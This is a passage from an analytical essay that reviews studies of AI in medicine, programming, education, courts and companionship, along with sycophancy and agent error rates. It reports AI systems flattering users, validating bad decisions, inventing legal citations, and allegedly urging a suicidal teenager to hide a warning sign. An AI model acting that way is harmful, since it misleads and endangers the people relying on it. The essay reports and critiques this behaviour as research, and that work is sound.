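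GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7 per cent of its conversations with participants. Participants often had not told it enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 31 percentage points less often than GPT-4o had in the conversations, because they did not pick the right suggestion from those it gave them.

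Only 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7 per cent of the conditions participants wrote down. Participants filtered the suggestions hardly better than chance, so *q* in the formula was close to zero. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

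People were worse at naming conditions with a language model than without one. The models made no measurable difference to how well people decided what to do, which matters more to a sick person. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The trial ran between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced the three models it tested.

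Better models might not help much, though, if the problem is in the conversation. Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how much it helps.

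Newer evidence on patients is harder to interpret. According to *CARE-Bench*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product, on written cases in 2026. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home. These results are bad, but without a comparison group they cannot show that anyone would have been better off with a search engine. The reply *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure to how such tests pose questions. Neither the study nor the reply overturns the finding of Bean and colleagues or confirms it for current models.

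### A second opinion for clinicians

GPT-4o, one of the models in that experiment, did better in a different role. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its medical records software as a tool called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. At several points in the visit, AI Consult checks what the officer has typed and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal, but has to open a red one before continuing.

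Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate and recommended that she check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

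*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent doctors who read the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so it would be good to have an independent check of the results.

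Much of the work went into the alerts rather than the model. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, but early tests produced red alerts whenever part of a patient's history was missing. The staff could not have acted on them all and would have begun to ignore them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Needless alerts take time to check, and users who get too many will skip important ones too.

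Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test, a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients who saw one of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the AI Consult tool. In a sample of records rated by a panel, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

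The main outcome, however, was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The AI group had a higher raw failure rate but lower adjusted odds of failure, presumably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

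The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, because so few treatments fail in primary care. The trial found better medical decisions on paper, no clear sign of harm, and no proof that patients benefited. The tool cost four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

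Since most of the tool's advice was good, many officers in this trial must have trusted it too little, and automation bias was not the main problem. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel disagreed with how far the officers had followed it in 72 per cent of cases.

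Both experiments used GPT-4o, so the difference between their results cannot be due entirely to the model. The British participants had to work out which symptoms to mention, whereas AI Consult received notes from a clinical officer trained to examine patients. The officer had also usually formed an opinion before the alert appeared, and could recognise and dismiss a foolish suggestion in seconds. In that arrangement, an error by the model mostly wastes a little time, and a correct alert may catch something serious.

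Users' training alone does not guarantee that they will benefit from a language model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with either a language model or conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although it did well on the cases by itself.

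### Programmers who felt faster

In a study by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list tasks they needed to do on their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken 80.

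Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2025) was much more confident that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows programmers down. If METR is right about these estimates, people who are worse off with an AI system may not notice, and their enthusiasm for it is poor evidence that it helps them.

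METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR also thinks that these figures understate the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose, for example, that a programmer has seven tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and three that take two hours each with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 95 hours to 41,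 but if the programmer leaves out the three big tasks, the measured effect will be zero.

The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025 and not a reliable guide to current ones. METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Its survey from May does not settle the matter either. Respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while they put the increase in the value of their work at a factor of 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the earlier experiment.

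A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a whole medium-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's head of technology told his engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, up to April 2026. By then, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

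The company did not assign AI at random, so some of that rise may have other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer with co-workers in the same month, their main estimate was a 46 per cent increase. Two stricter methods for estimating the average effect of adoption gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with practice, but the true size of the gain remains uncertain.

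AI seemed to help much more with newer projects than with older ones. Adopting it was associated with 44 per cent more pull requests in projects started since 2022 and 12 per cent more in older ones, though the 12 per cent increase could be due to chance. METR's first experiment fits this pattern, because its programmers worked on mature projects that they had known for five years on average. Programmers who know a project well have less to gain from AI and more reason to reject its output.

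Reviewers also had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. This looks like the invented example, in which a more productive tool leads people to check less. But developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, or fix bugs at a higher rate soon after adding AI-written code.

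There are at least two possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, in which case *q* never fell. Or the errors may take years to show, as when code works but nobody understands it well enough to change it. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, and point out that their measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

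### Practice that does not teach

The formula applies to each task separately, so it is a poor guide to education, where pupils do one task to learn how to do the next one alone. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in a Turkish secondary school. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that their teachers had helped to design and that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

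During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, which had no chatbot, and those with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the control group.

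The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they misjudged the tool's effect on them, as METR's programmers had. The tutoring version removed the harm but did not produce better exam results than books and notes. The experiment used a 2023 model, but a newer one might not do better. If a chatbot solves more of the exercises correctly, pupils have less reason to work through them, so the harm could grow with accuracy unless the tool is designed to withhold answers.

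### A person and a machine together

These trials differ so much that it helps to look at many experiments at once. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations.

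People are worse off with an AI system when they do worse with it than they would alone. The second result gets more attention and is easy to misread as showing this. If a doctor using a machine does slightly worse than the machine alone, but better than a doctor without one, the patient is still better off. Bean and colleagues did find that participants were worse at naming conditions with an AI system than without one, but this was not the average result across the experiments.

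A person using an AI system can be less accurate than the better of the two would be alone. Suppose that a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent. The doctor cannot tell when the machine is wrong, so she follows it in three cases out of four, in effect picked at random. She will then be right in 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85 per cent of cases, which is well above her own 70 but below the machine's 90. To beat the machine, she would have to overrule it mainly when it is wrong. If instead she is right 90 per cent of the time and the machine 70, following it at random in even a quarter of cases lowers her accuracy to 85 per cent, and she would be better off without it.

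Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with an AI to whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed people. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing an AI's mistakes. The combination also did worse when the task was to decide between options, while results were more promising when it was to create something, such as a text. This may be because a writer can keep only the good parts of a draft, while someone choosing between two diagnoses has to accept one or the other.

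The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most tested kinds of AI older than today's chatbots. As models overtake people at more tasks, more of their uses will be ones where a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone. That strengthens the case for letting AI make some decisions alone. It also means that a person assigned to check the AI may add little, because people can't reliably spot mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves.

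The trials suggest that people benefit most when they can easily tell good answers from bad ones, as the clinical officers could but the members of the public could not. It also helps if the tool gets the information it needs even when the user doesn't know what is relevant. The person who decides how carefully to check should also be the one who suffers the consequences of errors, which often isn't so in legal work.

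### Invented cases in court

In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. They had filed a document, researched with ChatGPT, that relied on at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a court decision exists, so a fabricated citation ought to be the easiest of all errors to catch, with *q* near 100 per cent and a low *c*.

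Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. On 17 May 2026 the database had 1,455 entries. The vendor Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by the firm LawDistrict. Of these, 53 per cent were citations of cases that do not exist, 26 per cent misrepresented a real case, and 20 per cent were false quotations. The last two kinds take more work to catch, because the checker has to read the decision as well as find it.

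A Louisiana lawyer showed clear automation bias in 2026 when he trusted an AI system to fix its own mistakes after seeing direct evidence that it made them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how he had Claude write a document for a personal injury case. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

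Charlotin's database doesn't show how common invented cases are in court filings, though people often cite it as if it did. An invented case gets on the list only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision, often because a volunteer has sent it in. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases then on the list a drop in the ocean of American litigation, and points out that the list leaves out errors that courts fail to detect. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

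The trend over time is also unclear. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that about 90 per cent of some 712 decisions dated from 2025. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the peak came early in the year. The fall could mean that models invent less, that lawyers check more, or that judges have tired of writing about the problem. Part of it could also be a reporting delay, since Charlotin adds some decisions months late.

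Researchers at Princeton gave the same hundred or so drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations it produced. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a significantly higher rate than the early GPT-4o models. If each citation carried that risk independently, about three in four documents with 20 citations would contain at least one invented case.

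The newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to look up, so checking took longer too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent even for specialised legal research tools, which search a collection of real decisions before answering. That article counted other kinds of error besides invented citations, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

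Some people in the database may have been no worse off with AI than without it. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers won despite their invented citations, because they were right on the merits. In the American cases, 60 per cent involved people without a lawyer. Some of them might otherwise have filed something incoherent or nothing at all, and for them a document with one false citation could be an improvement. The database lists only failures, so it cannot show how many people an AI-written document has helped.

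The other side and the court are more clearly worse off. They have to search for decisions that do not exist, and they save no time themselves. When a lawyer saves two minutes by not checking a citation, an opponent and a judge's clerk can easily lose an hour between them. Fines shift some of that loss back to the lawyer, who could have prevented it, but only when someone catches the error.

Judges and their staff use the same tools. A federal court in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law in dispute and attributed statements to people who did not exist. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court admitted that a law clerk had used generative AI but called the errors clerical. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case. An opponent or a judge can catch a false citation in a lawyer's filing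 before the court rules, but a court order takes effect at once, and its errors may stand unless the losing side can afford to appeal.

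## Can a chatbot harm people by pleasing them?

If someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, and it wrongly says yes, they will probably be pleased and may never find out that the advice was bad. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot invented a court case, by contrast, will be annoyed. This kind of sycophancy arises largely because developers train models on what people approve of.

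### How approval turns into agreement

In post-training, human raters typically compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally well-written honest one 55 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer's score, *r*, is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the best possible result of reinforcement learning, described earlier, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 7.4 times larger for the agreeing answer, so a model that used to agree half the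 time now agrees 88 per cent of the time. Real training mixes several rewards and may stop well short of this result, but a slight preference among raters can still produce a strong tendency to agree.

The raters don't have to want flattery. Someone who believes a false claim will naturally mark down an answer that corrects it.

In experiments, people have tended to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than answers that disapproved of what they had done. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, which agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. When asked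 which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

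The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the older rewards, and the flattering one wins by 3 points on users' thumbs. If the thumbs count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If they count for 30 per cent, the flattering one leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

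OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval as the training. The company gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

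This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check it. But it fits the general mechanism and is unflattering to the company.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common problem. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. Reddit's verdicts reflect its users' norms, but the researchers found a similar result when they used other judges.

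They then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, sycophantic answers had about the same effect whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them, so labelling answers as written by AI is unlikely to help much.

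The study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving one making people more contrite. It also did not establish who was right in the real conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral comparison, and in an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or become worse at seeing the other side. The two studies measured slightly different things, so both results can be right, but the effect of agreement alone may be smaller than the first study suggests.

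In the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 participants either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions or talked to no chatbot. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

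They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, or become less humble about their own opinions, and their mood was no different. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. This is evidence of a small harm, and three weeks is too short to show whether it grows or fades.

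### Weeks of company

Chatbots can also please people by being warm. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very friendly, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

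At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the friendly versions were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They estimate that friendliness produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. Friendliness had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being, and the confidence intervals largely rule out an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

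Developers mostly train models on preferences collected after a single conversation, when friendliness is most appealing, so they will overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

Research on heavy use is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5), after adjusting for their initial loneliness and dependence. But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The study also had no comparison group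 without a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots at two points in time. According to its title, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being. But in one of its analyses, among people who had continued to use the chatbots, neither how intensely they had used them nor whether they had used them for companionship significantly predicted later well-being (coefficients from −0.05 to −0.01).

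Some studies find benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about unpleasant subjects, though the study could not show whether this lasted. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students given a chatbot designed to support well-being did better than students without it. It also cites an experiment in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting another participant assigned at random.

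In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days, some from a chatbot that had information about them and some from one that did not. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. Five days is short, but Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference over a month. These findings are some evidence against the common worry that chatbots will become more seductive as they remember more about their users.

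For the average adult, the measured effects of using a chatbot for a few weeks are small and sometimes good. But averages from a few thousand volunteers cannot reveal a severe harm that happens to one user in a hundred thousand, which is the kind the lawsuits allege.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his only confidant and displaced his family and friends. *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*, an opinion essay published by First Things in early 2026, quotes the complaint. When Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it out of sight and to make their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". Carlini thinks almost any other reply, including a refusal to answer, would have been better.

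OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true. The company has said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This is plausibly because a model's next words depend on all the text before them, so a long, intimate conversation may outweigh what the model learned from short examples in training.

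In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day. Four blame ChatGPT for suicides, and three come from people who say it provoked a mental health crisis. Families have also sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and its backer Google. In May 2025, a Florida judge let one of those cases proceed as a claim about a defective product. At that stage, she rejected the companies' defenses based on free speech and Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Google and Character.AI settled five cases on confidential terms in January 2026.

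A settlement does not establish what caused a death. When First Things published its essay, no case had gone far enough to set a precedent on whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. The messages quoted in the complaints may be undisputed, but the plaintiffs chose them, and a court would still have to decide whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

### What a million troubled users would mean

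In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in their conversations. In a given week, 0.15 per cent of users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. First Things calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first and third groups each contain 1.2 million people and the second contains 560,000.

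The figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed any of these people, whom the essay treats as possible casualties. Among 800 million people, many will be suicidal in any week whether or not they have a chatbot, and some will write to it because they are already desperate. Crisis lines also get calls from many suicidal people, and that isn't evidence that the lines make them suicidal. To show that ChatGPT did harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have been in crisis without it.

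The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of users are at risk, and that the detection software catches 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. It would also miss anyone who never mentions their plans. Still, the figures show that ChatGPT has a very large number of conversations in which a bad answer could be fatal.

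### Would a better model please people less?

Carlini lists sycophancy among the harms that language models cause because they work. A flattering model does work as judged by its reward, since people approve of it, trust it and come back, but it fails to give users what they need. A more capable model could therefore reduce the harm by being better at noticing that a user is losing touch with reality, or increase it by being better at working out what that user wants to hear.

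The second possibility is worse than it sounds, because people tend to notice crude flattery or be put off by it. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendliest version of their model put people off and that attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. OpenAI's update was so blatant that users noticed it within days, but they might not have noticed subtler flattery. Kirk and colleagues also used an AI judge to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025 the typical model was a little below the level at which attachment peaked.

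Developers can make chatbots less eager to please. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and reported that it gave unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations 65 to 80 per cent less often. This is encouraging, but OpenAI defined what counts as satisfactory, and the figure doesn't measure what happened to the people who read the answers.

Outsiders could track the behaviour by running the same tests on every new model, using posts that the models have not seen in training and conversations that last for weeks. Tracking the harm is much harder. If a chatbot raised the yearly risk of suicide from 10 to 12 in 100,000, a standard trial would need more than four million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

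Companies like OpenAI are in a better position, since they already try out new versions on some of their users. Suppose a million people get a less agreeable model and another million keep the old one. At OpenAI's rate, about 1,500 people with the old model would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If only 1,350 did with the new one, the difference would be nearly three times what chance would typically produce. The company would also have to ask people how they felt, because some might confide less in a colder chatbot without feeling any better.

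## Do frequent errors make a catastrophe less likely or more likely?

An agent that keeps making mistakes will struggle to carry out a long, harmful plan. But if the agent controls something important, a single mistake could cause a catastrophe. Whether frequent errors make a catastrophe less or more likely therefore depends largely on what happens after an error occurs.

### How errors add up

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that errors accumulate in a language model's output. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that no later token can bring it back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then

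(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance that a model has made no errors is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. LeCun presents this as a weakness of language models, but it is also reassuring. If the same calculation applies to an agent's actions, a plan that needs several hundred correct actions in a row will almost always fail, including a plan to do harm.

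The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Models now write working programs of well over 1,000 tokens, so either their error rate per token is far below 1 per cent or they recover from many of their errors.

Agents have the best chance of recovering from errors because they see the results of their actions. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1 per cent per step becomes 0.1 per cent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared transcripts of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, and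 a plan to harm people in the real world would probably involve many such situations.

Errors also cluster on hard tasks, so the formula underestimates the success rate on long ones. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step and the other half 1.9 per cent, an average of 1 per cent. For tasks of 500 steps, the formula applied to that average predicts a success rate of 0.7 per cent, but the true rate would be 30 per cent, with nearly all the successes coming from the easier half.

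### Time horizons and half-lives

METR measures how long a task can be before a model's errors usually make it fail. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR timed people on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

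Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these results about as well as METR's curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If *T* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*),

and the horizon at any other success rate *p* is *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The success rate halves with every additional *T*, as the amount of a radioactive substance does with every half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. It would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 per cent success and only 14 minutes at 99 per cent.

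This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would then have completed 6 per cent of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average may mix stronger and weaker people, as in the example of easy and hard tasks.

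In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's 2025 paper, 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. If the same ratio held, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours, somewhat less than the 5 hours that Ord's model implies.

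The difference between the two models grows at the extremes. METR's curve has the form

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Values of β between 0.8 and 1 give roughly the measured gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. The table shows what each model implies for *T* = 16 hours.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
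|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 53 hours | 144 hours | 249 hours |

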